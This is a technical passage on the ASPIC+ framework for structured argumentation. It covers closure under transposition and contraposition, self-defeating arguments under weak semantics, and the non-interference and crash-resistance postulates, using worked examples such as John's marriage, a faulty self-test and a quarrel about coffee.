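Here {penguin} ⊢ feathered, so contraposition would require {¬feathered} ⊢ ¬penguin. One transposition of the second rule is ¬feathered, bird → ¬penguin, but bird cannot be derived from ¬feathered alone. The other is ¬feathered, penguin → ¬bird, which cannot be applied without penguin. The set of rules is therefore not closed under contraposition, even though it is closed under transposition.

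The other counterexample has five rules:

- p → q
- ¬q → r
- r → ¬p
- ¬r → q
- p → ¬r

The set lacks ¬q → ¬p, the transposition of the first rule, so it is not closed under transposition. It is still closed under contraposition, because the second and third rules lead from ¬q to r and then to ¬p, and all the other inferences also have their contrapositives.

The difference between transposition and contraposition matters when the strict rules express a logic. If a user includes every valid inference of propositional logic as a strict rule, the set satisfies both conditions. A user can instead include a few logical axioms and a single rule, modus ponens, which leads from φ and "φ implies ψ" to ψ. Its transposition is modus tollens, which leads from ¬ψ and "φ implies ψ" to ¬φ. This smaller set is not closed under transposition because it lacks modus tollens. Contraposition still holds, because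 the same conclusion can be derived from the axioms in several steps. Modgil and Prakken prove that contraposition also holds for strict rules taken from the much wider class of logics that fit Alfred Tarski's abstract definition of logical consequence, given natural assumptions about negation.

Both conditions are sufficient for the theorem, but neither is necessary. Caminada notes that Phan Minh Dung and Phan Minh Thang found more general conditions in 2014, using an approach that considers little of an argument's structure beyond its conclusion and subarguments. Their self-contradiction axiom concerns minimal inconsistent sets, meaning sets from which strict rules derive a contradiction, but from no proper subset of which they do. For every member φ of such a set S, the axiom requires that S ⊢ ¬φ. Unlike contraposition, it allows the derivation of ¬φ to use φ itself.

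A version of John's case satisfies this axiom without satisfying transposition or contraposition. Keep the two original strict rules and add two others in place of their transpositions:

- married → spouse
- bachelor → ¬spouse
- married, ¬spouse → ¬married
- bachelor, spouse → ¬bachelor

The system can no longer conclude that a person is unmarried just from the claim that they have no spouse. It also needs the claim that they are married. This is enough for consistency, because the argument for "¬married" still takes all its defeasible steps from the two conflicting arguments. But this argument also contains the argument for "married", so it defeats itself as well as its target. The same is true of the argument for "¬bachelor".

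No conflict-free set can contain either of these self-defeating arguments, and no other argument defeats them. The only complete extension is therefore {A₁, A₂}, so even under preferred semantics the only accepted conclusions are that John wears a ring and that he goes to nightclubs. Both sets of rules satisfy the postulates, but full transposition lets a credulous reasoner accept either that John is married or that he is not, while the weaker axiom allows neither conclusion.

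### Conflicts that run in one direction

So far, two formulas conflict only if one is the negation of the other. The full version of ASPIC+ lets the user list, for each formula, the formulas that conflict with it. If φ and ψ are on each other's lists, they are contradictories. If φ is on ψ's list but ψ is not on φ's, φ is a contrary of ψ.

Declaring formulas contradictory can save a user from writing extra rules. If the user declares "married" and "bachelor" contradictory, A₃ and A₄ rebut each other directly, and John's case gives the correct result even without transposition. This does not help with the budget example, where any two of the three purchases are compatible.

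Contraries are useful for assumptions that hold only in the absence of evidence. In logic programs, for example, ∼guilty means that there is no proof of guilt. An argument for "guilty" attacks an argument that relies on ∼guilty. The reverse attack would make no sense, since assuming there is no proof of guilt is not evidence of innocence. Attacks by contraries succeed as defeats whatever the preferences. Prakken (2010) explains that if such an attack could fail against a stronger target, both arguments might end up in the same extension.

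One-sided conflict can still break consistency if its target is strict. Let p be a contrary of q, and take two rules:

- → q
- ⇒ p

The argument for p cannot attack the argument for q, because a strict rule produced q. The argument for q cannot attack the argument for p, because q is not on the list of formulas that conflict with p. With no attacks, every complete extension contains both arguments. But p is on q's list, so direct consistency fails in its general form, which forbids accepting two formulas if either is on the other's list. Transposition cannot repair this, since → q has no transpositions.

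ASPIC+ excludes such theories by requiring well-formedness, which means that a formula with a contrary must not be an axiom or the consequent of a strict rule. Prakken's 2010 version of this condition was too weak. Among other things, it barred the consequents of defeasible rules, but not ordinary premises, from being contraries of strict conclusions. Modgil and Prakken replaced it because it allowed counterexamples to some of the results.

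They defend the condition by arguing that it would be counterintuitive for a formula like ∼guilty to be an axiom or a strict conclusion. This is plausible for assumptions about missing proof. But the framework lets users declare any conflict to be one-sided, and the condition then forbids some of the resulting theories instead of letting the framework determine what to accept. A user can avoid the problem by declaring p and q contradictory, so that the strict argument for q defeats the argument for p. This changes the meaning of the conflict, though, and the user may have had good reason to make it one-sided.

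### Should strict rules work backwards?

Closure under transposition is easiest to accept for logical rules and definitions. It is more controversial for rules about a particular subject, which people often write with one direction in mind. Suppose a regulation makes every unsigned application invalid:

- unsigned → invalid

The transposed rule leads from "¬invalid" to "¬unsigned". A confirmation sent by the office is a defeasible reason to think that the application is valid, so with the transposed rule the system can argue that the applicant signed the form. This argument rebuts a clerk's report that the signature is missing. A drafter of the regulation might object that validity depends on the signature and not the other way round. A logic program would never produce the argument, because it applies rules only forwards.

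*The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* gives the standard reply, that the backward inference is part of what it means for a rule to have no exceptions. On this view, the confirmation is evidence that the form was signed, even though the application's validity did not cause the signature. The clerk's report can still win if it is the stronger argument. If the backward inference seems wrong even as evidence, the office probably sometimes accepts unsigned forms, in which case the rule should be defeasible.

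The tutorial also shows what can go wrong without transposition. Suppose that John's case contains only one strict rule:

- ring ⇒ married
- clubs ⇒ bachelor
- married → ¬bachelor

Suppose the rule about clubs is stronger than the rule about rings, and arguments are compared by last link. The argument for "¬bachelor" depends on the weaker rule, so its attack on "bachelor" fails. The argument for "bachelor" cannot attack "¬bachelor", because "¬bachelor" comes from a strict rule. No argument defeats another, so the system accepts both that John is a bachelor and that he is not. Adding bachelor → ¬married solves the problem, because the argument for "bachelor" can then be extended to "¬married" and defeat "married".

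If the two defeasible rules are equally strong, the one-way version is consistent, but its answer is arbitrary. The argument for "¬bachelor" defeats the argument for "bachelor" and nothing defeats it, so John is married. If the user had written the same incompatibility as bachelor → ¬married, John would have been a bachelor. Whatever one's view about meaning, this seems to me a good reason to want both directions when the rule expresses an incompatibility.

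Some researchers prefer to reserve strict rules for logic and put "married implies not bachelor" in the knowledge base as an axiom. The backward inference still follows by contraposition in classical logic. This approach also brings in the classical rules that allow anything to be derived from a contradiction, which threatens non-interference.

### Defeasible rules need not contrapose

The theorem does not require this of defeasible rules. Its proof reverses only the strict part of an argument and stops at the last defeasible step. D attacks that step directly, so the proof does not need to reverse the defeasible rule.

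This is fortunate, because many defeasible rules are unreliable when contraposed. Men usually have no beard, but it does not follow that people with beards are usually not men. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* also describes philosophical arguments that reasons for doing, preferring or valuing something do not contrapose.

The tutorial uses Tweety to show what happens if defeasible rules are written as implications in classical logic, with an added premise that everything is normal. Birds normally fly, penguins are abnormal birds with respect to flying, and animals observed to be penguins normally are penguins. Tweety is observed to be a penguin. Assuming that Tweety is a normal bird gives an argument that Tweety is not a penguin, and therefore that the observation was abnormal. The user can block this argument by giving the assumption about observations priority over the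 assumption about birds, but some critics call that ad hoc. If "normally" is instead expressed as a defeasible rule, there is no argument that Tweety is not a penguin.

Logicians agree that "if p then normally q" does not deductively entail "if not q then normally not p", but they disagree about whether the second can be inferred defeasibly from the first. An ASPIC+ user can include or omit the reversed defeasible rule, and the theorem holds either way.

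## A self-defeating argument and the semantics that lose closure

Complete extensions are closed under strict rules because they contain everything they defend. Some semantics relax the demand for defence, and Caminada gives an example, adapted from Pollock, that causes trouble for them:

- → a
- a ⇒ b, a rule whose name is c
- b → ¬c
- c → ¬b

Suppose that a machine runs a self-test and then displays the message "self-test faulty". Let a stand for the fact that the message appeared, b for the claim that the self-test is faulty, and c for the claim that the message is good evidence of a fault. If the self-test is faulty, its messages are not good evidence. The rules yield three arguments:

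- A₁: → a
- A₂: A₁ ⇒ b
- A₃: A₂ → ¬c

No argument concludes c, so the last rule never applies. It is the transposition of b → ¬c, and including it makes the strict rules meet the conditions of the ASPIC+ theorem. A₃ concludes that the rule a ⇒ b does not apply. It therefore undercuts both A₂, which uses that rule, and itself, since it contains A₂. There are no other defeats, whether rebuttal is restricted or unrestricted.

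No conflict-free set can contain A₃, and no other argument defeats it, so no conflict-free set can defend A₂. The only complete extension is therefore {A₁}. Grounded and preferred semantics accept only the conclusion a, and the set {a} is consistent and closed. Stable semantics has no extension, because a stable extension would have to defeat A₃ without containing it, and only A₃ defeats A₃.

### The case for discounting self-defeating arguments

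A₃ prevents the acceptance of b even though nobody could accept A₃. Blümel, König and Ulbricht (2024), in *Weak Admissibility for ABA via Abstract Set-Attacks*, describe a debate in which this kind of result seems wrong. One participant cites climate change studies available online. Another objects that everything on the internet is false, which they read on social media. The objection discredits itself along with the studies, so it seems unreasonable to demand a separate counterargument before relying on the studies.

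Another reason concerns cycles of defeats. Preferred semantics can accept either of two arguments that defeat each other, but none of three that form a cycle of defeats. Gaggl and Woltran (2013) list equal treatment of odd and even cycles as an advantage of CF2, one of the semantics defined below. Cramer and Bhadra (2020), in *Technical Report of "Deductive Joint Support for Rational Unrestricted Rebuttal"*, also cite psychological studies in which CF2 and a variant called SCF2 were good models of how people evaluate arguments.

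### Four alternatives to ordinary defence

Naive semantics selects the maximal conflict-free sets. The conflict-free sets in the machine example are ∅, {A₁}, {A₂} and {A₁, A₂}, so the only naive extension is {A₁, A₂}.

Stage semantics selects the conflict-free sets that, together with the arguments they defeat, cover as much of the graph as possible. Dvorak and Gaggl (2012) trace it to work by Verheij in 1996. Semi-stable semantics applies the same test, but only to complete extensions. Neither A₁ nor A₂ defeats anything, so {A₁, A₂} covers the most and is the only stage extension.

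CF2, which Baroni, Giacomin and Guida introduced in 2005, divides the graph into strongly connected components. These are the largest groups in which every argument can reach every other by following defeats. An argument that shares no cycle with another argument forms a component alone. CF2 starts with the components that receive no defeats from outside, then follows the defeats to later ones. In each component, it first removes any arguments that those already chosen from earlier components defeat. If the rest still forms a single component, CF2 picks a maximal conflict-free subset of it. Otherwise, it divides the rest into components and repeats the procedure.

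In the earlier graph of five arguments, a CF2 extension can contain P and any one argument from the cycle of R, S and T, while the preferred extension containing P is just {P}. In the machine example, each argument is its own component. CF2 accepts A₁, accepts nothing from the component of A₃, and then accepts A₂ because no accepted argument defeats it. The result is again {A₁, A₂}.

Weak admissibility, which Baumann, Brewka and Ulbricht proposed in 2020, requires a form of defence, but only against arguments that could themselves be acceptable. For a set E, the reduct is the graph that remains after removing E and everything E defeats. E is weakly admissible if it is conflict-free and no argument that defeats a member of E belongs to a weakly admissible set of the reduct. The definition is recursive, but each step applies it to a smaller graph.

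The reduct for E = {A₁, A₂} contains only A₃. The reduct's only conflict-free set is ∅, so A₃ belongs to no weakly admissible set. E therefore need not defend against A₃ and is weakly admissible. It is also the weakly grounded extension and, because no larger set is conflict-free, the weakly preferred one.

All four approaches thus accept a and b. They should also accept ¬c by the rule b → ¬c, but the only argument for ¬c is A₃, which no conflict-free set can contain. So closure fails even though the strict rules are closed under transposition. Any semantics with conflict-free extensions can satisfy closure here only by leaving out A₂.

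This follows directly from the definitions, and published results agree. Cramer and Bhadra report that CF2, SCF2, stage and a variant called stage2 violate closure even with restricted rebut. In *Defining Defense in Abstract Argumentation from Scratch*, Blümel (2022) finds violations for weak admissibility and several related semantics.

Both consistency postulates hold in the machine example, since a, b and ¬c do not contradict one another. The missing conclusion still matters, because someone who accepted all three would believe that the self-test is faulty while denying that the only evidence for this is good.

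### Accepting a conclusion against a known fact

A smaller example shows that naive semantics can also lose indirect consistency. Heyninck and Straßer, in *Rationality and maximal consistent sets for a fragment of ASPIC+ without undercut*, consider a strict premise ¬p and a presumption p. Written as rules, these are:

- → ¬p
- ⇒ p

The argument for ¬p defeats the argument for p, which cannot attack it back because the argument for ¬p is strict. But the set that contains only the argument for p is a naive extension, because it is conflict-free and adding the argument for ¬p would create a conflict. The strict rule → ¬p has no antecedents, so applying the strict rules to this extension's conclusions gives both p and ¬p.

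Stage, CF2 and weakly preferred semantics all accept only ¬p here. Stage semantics is not safe in general, however. Dvorak and Gaggl point out that it can fail to accept even undefeated arguments in every extension. To see how this affects consistency, suppose that the message in the machine example is now only a presumption, and let d mean that this presumption applies. We know d for certain, but there is also a defeasible reason to doubt it:

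- → d
- ⇒ ¬d
- ⇒ a, a rule whose name is d
- a ⇒ b, a rule whose name is c
- b → ¬c
- c → ¬b

The argument for ¬d undercuts the arguments for a, b and ¬c, so the set containing only that argument covers every argument except the one for d. The set of arguments for d, a and b covers every argument except the self-defeating one for ¬c. Neither set covers everything that the other does, and no conflict-free set covers the whole graph, so both are stage extensions. The first accepts ¬d even though → d is a strict rule. It is a stage extension because the argument for ¬d is the only argument, apart from the self-defeating one itself, that defeats the self-defeating argument.

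### Deleting the self-defeating argument first

Removing self-defeating arguments before applying an ordinary semantics does not avoid these problems. In the original machine example, this leaves A₁ and A₂ with no defeats between them. Every complete-based semantics then selects {A₁, A₂}, and closure fails as before because the deletion removed the only argument for ¬c.

Caminada concludes that anyone who removes a class of arguments must check again that the postulates hold. Here the deletion undermines the proof of closure, which requires the argument that applies the strict rule to be in the graph. The separate method of deleting inconsistent arguments, used to protect non-interference, would leave A₃ in place because the conclusions of its subarguments, a, b and ¬c, are consistent.

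### Separating the source of a self-defeating argument from its victims

The climate debate and the machine example differ in one important respect. The studies have no part in the claim that everything online is false, whereas b is a premise of the argument that defeats it. Blümel has an example that contains both kinds of target:

- → q
- q ⇒ p
- p → ¬p
- q ⇒ t, a rule whose name is p

There are four arguments:

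- B₁: → q
- B₂: B₁ ⇒ p
- B₃: B₂ → ¬p
- B₄: B₁ ⇒ t

The strict rule p → ¬p is its own transposition if double negations cancel. With restricted rebut, B₃ defeats itself, B₂ and B₄. Blümel would like to accept t but not p, because p leads to its own negation and the only objection to t comes from an argument that nobody can accept. Grounded and preferred semantics reject both. Weakly preferred semantics accepts both, which violates closure and indirect consistency.

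No semantics based only on this graph can consistently favour t. B₂ and B₄ have the same defeater and defeat nothing, so swapping them leaves the graph unchanged. If some extension contained B₄ but not B₂, another would have to contain B₂ but not B₄. The relevant difference, that B₃ contains B₂, is missing from the graph. To keep closure, a defender of weak admissibility therefore has to add information about how the arguments were built.

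Blümel does this with a construction adapted from Cramer and Bhadra. Whenever a strict rule leads from an argument X to an argument Y, the construction adds an artificial argument D. D defeats X, and Y defeats D. One can read D as the reasoning that Y's conclusion is false and so X's must be false too. Rules with several antecedents need more artificial arguments to achieve the same effect.

Here D defeats B₂, and only B₃ defeats D. D does not defeat itself, so we cannot ignore D when checking an extension that contains B₂. The weakly preferred extension of the enlarged graph is {B₁, B₄, D}. Removing D leaves the conclusions q and t, as Blümel wanted. In the machine example, the same construction leaves only a.

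Blümel proves that with this change, weakly complete, weakly preferred and weakly grounded semantics satisfy closure. They also satisfy both consistency postulates if the strict rules and premises are consistent. The change does not work for every weak semantics. One family builds on Dondio and Longo's proposal that undecided attackers should not block an argument. With unrestricted rebut, its preferred version still accepts that John is both married and a bachelor in a theory with the same form as his case.

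Cramer and Bhadra observe that the construction does not restore closure for CF2 either. With Blümel's rules and unrestricted rebut, for example, B₂ also defeats B₃, so B₂, B₃ and D form a cycle and belong to one component. CF2 can choose B₂ from that component and so accept p without ¬p. Cramer and Bhadra suggest changing CF2 itself so that each choice within a component has to respect strict rules. The division into components would also follow strict steps backwards as well as defeats forwards, so that the status of a conclusion can affect its antecedents. They leave the details to future work.

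With this construction, closure can fail even under ordinary preferred semantics. Cramer and Friese discovered that the original proof of closure overlooked strict rules without antecedents. Consider the version of the budget example in which we have already bought Z. With unrestricted rebut, the argument for x defeats the argument for ¬x, and the argument for y defeats the argument for ¬y. Since x and z strictly imply ¬y, rejecting ¬y while accepting x now counts against z. One preferred extension therefore has x, y and ¬z among its conclusions, although → z is a strict rule.

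Cramer and Friese avoid this by requiring every extension to accept all strict arguments. But their semantics also requires every attacker of an accepted argument to be rejected. An undecided self-defeating argument can therefore still block otherwise acceptable arguments it attacks, which defenders of weak admissibility want to prevent.

Another option is to change what can attack what. In assumption-based argumentation, Blümel and colleagues find that weak admissibility can accept an assumption that implies its own contrary, because the graph shows the assumption as attacked by an argument built from it. They let sets of assumptions attack assumptions directly, so that such an assumption attacks itself. However, Berthold, Blümel and Rapberger (2025) show in *On Strong and Weak Admissibility in Non-Flat Assumption-Based Argumentation* that self-attacking assumptions cannot always be ignored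 when rules can derive assumptions.

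## A quarrel about coffee that blocks the weather forecast: non-interference and crash resistance

The strict rules in the examples so far concern particular subjects, such as marriage or a budget. A user who wants strict rules that apply to every subject can include φ₁, …, φₙ → ψ whenever ψ follows from φ₁, …, φₙ in classical propositional logic. If the facts are consistent, these rules meet the conditions of the ASPIC+ theorem, so consistency and closure hold under every complete-based semantics. But in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, and arguments built from defeasible rules often contradict one another.

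Caminada illustrates the danger with a disagreement about a cup of coffee. John says the coffee contains sugar, and Mary says it does not. Meanwhile, a weather forecaster predicts rain.

- → john (John says that there is sugar)
- → mary (Mary says that there is none)
- → forecast (the forecaster predicts rain)
- john ⇒ sugar
- mary ⇒ ¬sugar
- forecast ⇒ rain

Six arguments come straight from these rules:

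- J₁: → john
- J₂: J₁ ⇒ sugar
- M₁: → mary
- M₂: M₁ ⇒ ¬sugar
- W₁: → forecast
- W₂: W₁ ⇒ rain

J₂ and M₂ defeat each other, and neither has anything to do with the weather. However, "sugar" and "¬sugar" together imply every formula, so the strict rules include sugar, ¬sugar → ¬rain. This gives a seventh argument:

- X: J₂, M₂ → ¬rain

X defeats W₂, whose conclusion comes from a defeasible rule. Under restricted rebut, W₂ cannot defeat X in return, because X's conclusion, "¬rain", comes from a strict rule. J₂ and M₂ defeat each other, and X contains both, so each of them also defeats X.

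The grounded extension contains J₁, M₁, W₁ and whatever follows logically from the three facts. It contains neither J₂ nor M₂, so it cannot defend W₂, the argument for rain, against X, and W₂ is left out. The same construction produces an argument against any other defeasible conclusion, so a single disagreement reduces the grounded extension to the facts and their logical consequences. Unrestricted rebut does not help, because W₂ and X then defeat each other and the grounded extension still contains neither.

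Preferred semantics does better. One preferred extension contains J₂ and the other contains M₂. Each of these arguments defeats X and so defends W₂, so both extensions include the forecast of rain. According to Grooters and Prakken's *Two Aspects of Relevance in Structured Argumentation* (2016), Pollock first identified the problem and believed that this reasoning solved it, because his own semantics was equivalent to preferred semantics.

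### Two unreliable witnesses

Caminada showed in 2005 that it does not. Suppose that John also says that he is unreliable, and that Mary says the same about herself:

- → john-self
- → mary-self
- john-self ⇒ ¬j
- mary-self ⇒ ¬m

Here j means that we can rely on what John says. It names both rules that take John's word for something, john ⇒ sugar and john-self ⇒ ¬j. In the same way, m names both rules that rely on Mary. There are four new arguments:

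- J₃: → john-self
- J₄: J₃ ⇒ ¬j
- M₃: → mary-self
- M₄: M₃ ⇒ ¬m

J₄ undercuts J₂. It also undercuts itself, since our only reason to think John unreliable is that John says so. M₄ likewise undercuts M₂ and itself. No conflict-free set can contain J₄ or M₄, and no admissible set can defeat them, so no admissible set can contain J₂ or M₂ either. Only J₂ or M₂ could defend W₂ against X, so no admissible set can contain W₂.

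The only complete extension now consists of the five facts and their logical consequences. Rain is therefore no longer a conclusion under grounded, preferred, semi-stable or any other semantics with admissible extensions.

Deleting the self-defeating J₄ and M₄ would only bring back the original quarrel, in which grounded semantics already fails. The undercuts do matter for preferred semantics, where *Rationality and maximal consistent sets for a fragment of ASPIC+ without undercut* proves that the problem disappears without them, given some restrictions on preferences.

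### The two postulates

Caminada, Carnielli and Dunne introduced two postulates against such effects in 2012. Both are criteria of relevance in the sense of Borg and Straßer, who study in *Relevance in Structured Argumentation* whether conclusions survive when irrelevant information is added. The postulates treat information as irrelevant if it shares no atoms with the original theory.

A theory T consists of a consistent set of facts, defeasible rules with their names, and an ordering of those rules. Every theory uses the same strict rules, those of classical logic. Two theories are disjoint if they share no atoms, and T₁ ∪ T₂ merges their facts, rules, names and orderings. For a semantics σ, Cnσ(T) is the collection of conclusion sets that T yields, one for each extension. For a set of atoms A, we obtain Cnσ(T)|A by removing every formula that contains an atom outside A from each of these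 conclusion sets.

A system satisfies non-interference under σ if, for every two disjoint theories T₁ and T₂:

Cnσ(T₁)|Atoms(T₁) = Cnσ(T₁ ∪ T₂)|Atoms(T₁)

The left side needs the restriction too, because classical logic lets even the weather theory conclude "rain or sugar".

Let T₁ be the weather theory and T₂ the original quarrel. Leaving out further logical consequences, grounded semantics gives:

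- Cn(T₁)|Atoms(T₁) = {{forecast, rain}}
- Cn(T₁ ∪ T₂)|Atoms(T₁) = {{forecast}}

The two results differ, so grounded semantics violates non-interference. Under preferred semantics, the merged theory has two extensions that differ only about sugar. Both become {forecast, rain} when restricted to the weather, so the equation holds. The equation fails once T₂ includes the admissions of unreliability, because the merged theory then yields only {{forecast}}.

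The other postulate, crash resistance, rules out a more drastic failure. A theory T that does not use every atom of the language is contaminating under σ if Cnσ(T) = Cnσ(T ∪ T′) for every T′ disjoint from T, so that adding T′ never changes the conclusions. A system is crash-resistant if it has no contaminating theories.

Non-interference implies crash resistance in any non-trivial system, meaning one where, for any set of atoms, we can write two theories over those atoms with different conclusions about them. Suppose that a theory T is contaminating, and take two such theories over atoms that T does not use. Merging either of them with T gives the same output as T alone. By non-interference, each merged theory must also preserve the added theory's conclusions about its own atoms. The two added theories would then have the same conclusions about those atoms, which contradicts how we chose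 them.

The converse fails. Under grounded semantics, the quarrel blocks the conclusion that it will rain, but not the fact that the forecaster predicted rain. Adding the weather theory therefore still changes the output, so the quarrel is not contaminating. More generally, suppose a theory has at least one complete extension and all its complete extensions are consistent. Adding an unrelated fact p then puts p into every extension, and none contained it before. With classical strict rules, crash resistance is therefore a weak requirement for any semantics that always provides an extension.

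### Why stable semantics can crash

Stable semantics does not always provide an extension. A stable extension must contain or defeat every argument. The theory with two unreliable witnesses, like the faulty self-test, has no stable extension because none could contain or defeat J₄. Adding the weather theory, or any other disjoint theory, does not add an argument that defeats J₄, so the combined theory's output is still empty and even unrelated facts are lost.

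This failure does not depend on classical logic. Grooters and Prakken give an example with a single defeasible rule, ⇒ ¬d, named d. The rule is a presumption that it does not itself apply. The only argument it yields defeats itself, so no stable extension exists, whatever unrelated information one adds.

Semi-stable semantics avoids the crash in both examples, and Caminada, Carnielli and Dunne count crash resistance among its advantages. Every finite graph has a semi-stable extension, but a system with all of classical logic generates infinitely many arguments, so this guarantee does not directly cover it. In the unreliable witnesses example, though, the only complete extension is also the semi-stable one, so the facts are still accepted.

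The rain is still missing from that extension. Semi-stable semantics deals with the absence of extensions, but it leaves X in the graph, so non-interference fails. It does better where the logic provides no argument like X. D'Agostino and Modgil report in *A Fully Rational Account of Structured Argumentation Under Resource Bounds* that the 2012 paper proved that semi-stable semantics satisfies both postulates for propositional logic programming and default logic.

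### Why the offending rule is hard to remove

An obvious response is to ban strict rules with inconsistent antecedents. That removes sugar, ¬sugar → ¬rain, but two other rules can do the same work:

- sugar → sugar ∨ ¬rain
- sugar ∨ ¬rain, ¬sugar → ¬rain

Each rule's antecedents are consistent. The second rule's antecedents are both true on a dry day with unsweetened coffee. If we apply the first rule to J₂, and then the second rule to the result and M₂, we again get an argument for "¬rain" that relies on both sides of the quarrel.

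One could instead replace classical logic with a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Grooters and Prakken tried two well-known ones and found that both violate consistency. The first is Newton da Costa's system Cω, in which a formula and its negation can both be true. From the fallible premises a, "a implies b" and "a implies ¬b", Cω yields arguments for b and for ¬b, but none against any of the premises. Restricted rebut does not allow attacks on b or ¬b, because strict rules produced them. With no attacks, a complete extension contains the arguments for both. The second, Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox, fails in a similar way, and Priest supplied the counterexample.

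Transposition helps to explain the difficulty. In classical logic, "sugar, rain → sugar" is a valid rule with a redundant antecedent. Transposing "rain" gives "sugar, ¬sugar → ¬rain". A set of strict rules that includes redundant antecedents and is closed under transposition therefore includes the troublesome rule. To avoid the difficulty, a system has to give up redundant antecedents, give up closure under transposition, or control which arguments may use the rule.

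According to D'Agostino and Modgil, Borg and Straßer prove non-interference for strict rules from a class of "pre-relevant" logics, in a setting without preferences. Classical logic does not belong to that class. Other systems widen rebuttal. The three remedies below keep restricted rebut and draw their strict inferences from classical logic.

### Deleting inconsistent arguments

ASPIC Lite, a system by Yining Wu and Mikołaj Podlaszewski, deletes inconsistent arguments before it applies a semantics. An argument is inconsistent if the conclusions of all its subarguments are jointly inconsistent. X is inconsistent because its subarguments conclude both "sugar" and "¬sugar", and the version that goes through "sugar ∨ ¬rain" is inconsistent too. Without such arguments, W₂ has no defeaters, and every complete extension includes the conclusion "rain", whether or not John and Mary call themselves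 unreliable.

Deleting self-defeating arguments can destroy closure, as the faulty self-test showed, but this deletion does not. The proof first shows that the conclusions of a complete extension are consistent. It adds the extension's arguments in stages, starting with the facts, then arguments with longer chains of defeasible rules. If a contradiction first appears at some stage, we can choose a set of accepted arguments that produces it, with as few members from the latest stage as possible, and set aside one of those latest-stage members, B.

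The remaining arguments imply the negation of B's conclusion. The argument that combines them is consistent, so it was not deleted. Any attack on it must target a part that the extension already accepts, so the extension defends it and must contain it. But it rebuts B, so the extension would not be conflict-free. Closure follows because a strict step from consistent conclusions creates a consistent argument, which is still in the graph.

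Non-interference rests on a property of classical logic. If Γ and Δ together imply ψ, and Δ shares no atoms with Γ or ψ, then either Δ is inconsistent or Γ alone implies ψ. The quarrel interfered with the forecast because Δ was inconsistent, which the deletion rules out. For any remaining argument about the weather that also uses information about coffee, there is an argument with the same conclusion that uses only information about the weather. This second argument uses no defeasible rules beyond those in the first, so it is open to no additional attacks.

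Wu and Podlaszewski prove that complete semantics satisfies all the postulates. Non-interference therefore also holds for grounded semantics, because the grounded extension is the smallest complete extension. Stable semantics can still crash, because deleting inconsistent arguments does not remove the consistent argument ⇒ ¬d.

The main restriction is that all defeasible rules must be equally strong, because deleting inconsistent arguments can violate consistency and closure when preferences are applied under the last-link principle. Checking arguments for consistency is also computationally hard. *Rationality and maximal consistent sets* adds that people in real debates usually expose an inconsistency by arguing, whereas ASPIC Lite has to screen for it in advance.

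### Limiting strict inference

Grooters and Prakken keep inconsistent arguments but allow fewer strict inferences. Their system, ASPIC*, uses weak implication, which Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed in 1970. A set Γ weakly implies ψ if some consistent subset of Γ implies ψ in classical logic. The set {sugar, ¬sugar} does not weakly imply "¬rain", because neither "sugar" nor "¬sugar" alone implies it.

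The two-step route through "sugar ∨ ¬rain" would remain open, however, because both steps are valid under weak consequence. Adding a weak consequence to the premises can yield conclusions that the original premises do not weakly imply. For example, the set {sugar, ¬sugar ∧ rain} weakly implies "rain". If we add "rain" to the set, we can infer "sugar ∧ rain", since "sugar" and "rain" are consistent. But the original set does not weakly imply "sugar ∧ rain", because "sugar" contradicts "¬sugar ∧ rain", the formula that gave us "rain".

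ASPIC* therefore lets an argument apply strict rules only to premises and the conclusions of defeasible rules, not to the conclusions of other strict rules. An argument may infer "sugar ∨ ¬rain" from J₂, but it cannot then combine this conclusion with M₂. No argument for "¬rain" remains to attack W₂.

Weak consequence is not closed under transposition, so the usual proof of consistency does not apply. For example, a, b, c, ¬a → a ∧ b is valid because the consistent subset {a, b} implies a ∧ b. Transposing c gives a, b, ¬(a ∧ b), ¬a → ¬c, which is not valid because no consistent subset of the antecedents implies ¬c. Grooters and Prakken instead use Dung and Thang's self-contradiction axiom. Weak consequence satisfies this axiom because removing any member from a minimally inconsistent set leaves a consistent set that implies that member's negation.

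Grooters and Prakken's results cover complete, grounded, preferred and stable semantics, and allow undercuts and preferences. As in the ASPIC+ theorem, the axioms must be consistent and the ordering of arguments reasonable. Because the system forbids chains of strict rules, they redefine closure to require only one strict step. They also add a postulate of logical closure, which requires an extension to accept whatever its conclusions weakly imply.

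Caminada objects that Grooters and Prakken prove only weaker properties than the original postulates. Their theorems seem to answer this objection for consistency and closure. They show that the conclusions of each extension are classically consistent, and for a consistent set, weak and classical consequence are the same. By logical closure, the accepted conclusions therefore include everything that follows from them in classical logic, so applying the strict rules repeatedly cannot add anything.

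The objection still applies to non-interference and crash resistance. Grooters and Prakken do not try to prove them, and argue that these postulates require more than protection from contradictions. For example, the rule ⇒ ¬d makes stable semantics crash without using any contradiction to derive unrelated conclusions. There is also a practical drawback, because a derivation that a mathematician would write in ten steps has to become a single strict inference, and the system still has to find a consistent set of antecedents that supports it.

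### Interference without a contradiction

D’Agostino and Modgil point out that redundant information can interfere even when it is consistent. An adaptation of their example uses two conflicting signs of the weather:

- → forecast
- → red-sky
- forecast ⇒ rain
- red-sky ⇒ ¬rain

Suppose the rule about forecasts is stronger. The argument from the red sky then fails to defeat the forecast, and grounded semantics predicts rain. We now add John's statement about the coffee, → john and john ⇒ sugar, without ranking the new rule against the others. Classical logic provides the strict rule ¬rain, sugar → ¬rain, so we can add John's irrelevant statement to the argument from the red sky.

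The padded argument uses two defeasible rules. Under the democratic comparison, it is weaker than the forecast only if both rules are weaker than the rule about forecasts, and the rule about John is not. The padded argument therefore defeats the forecast. The forecast also defeats the padded argument, by attacking the step from the red sky, so rain is no longer a justified conclusion under grounded semantics. This happens under both last link and weakest link. The elitist comparison avoids the problem here, because one weaker rule is enough to make the padded argument weaker than the forecast, so its attack fails.

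The padded argument is consistent and has only one strict step, so both ASPIC Lite with preferences and basic ASPIC* would allow it. Grooters and Prakken also study a version of ASPIC* that excludes the argument by banning redundant antecedents in strict rules. They prove that the ban leaves the conclusions unchanged if redundant antecedents never make an argument stronger. The democratic comparison does not meet that condition, and in this example the ban restores the forecast of rain.

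### Exposing inconsistency through argument

Dialectical ASPIC+ leaves the inconsistent argument X in the graph and supplies an argument that defeats it. It builds on the distinction between believing a claim and supposing it for the sake of argument, which D'Agostino and Modgil had applied to classical logic in *Classical Logic, Argument and Dialectic*. In a debate, people often suppose what their opponents say to show where it leads.

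An argument in this system has the form (Δ, Γ, φ). The conclusion φ rests on the fallible arguments in Δ, which the speaker is committed to, and those in Γ, which the speaker only supposes. An opponent can attack only the arguments in Δ, and the speaker may suppose only what the opponent is committed to.

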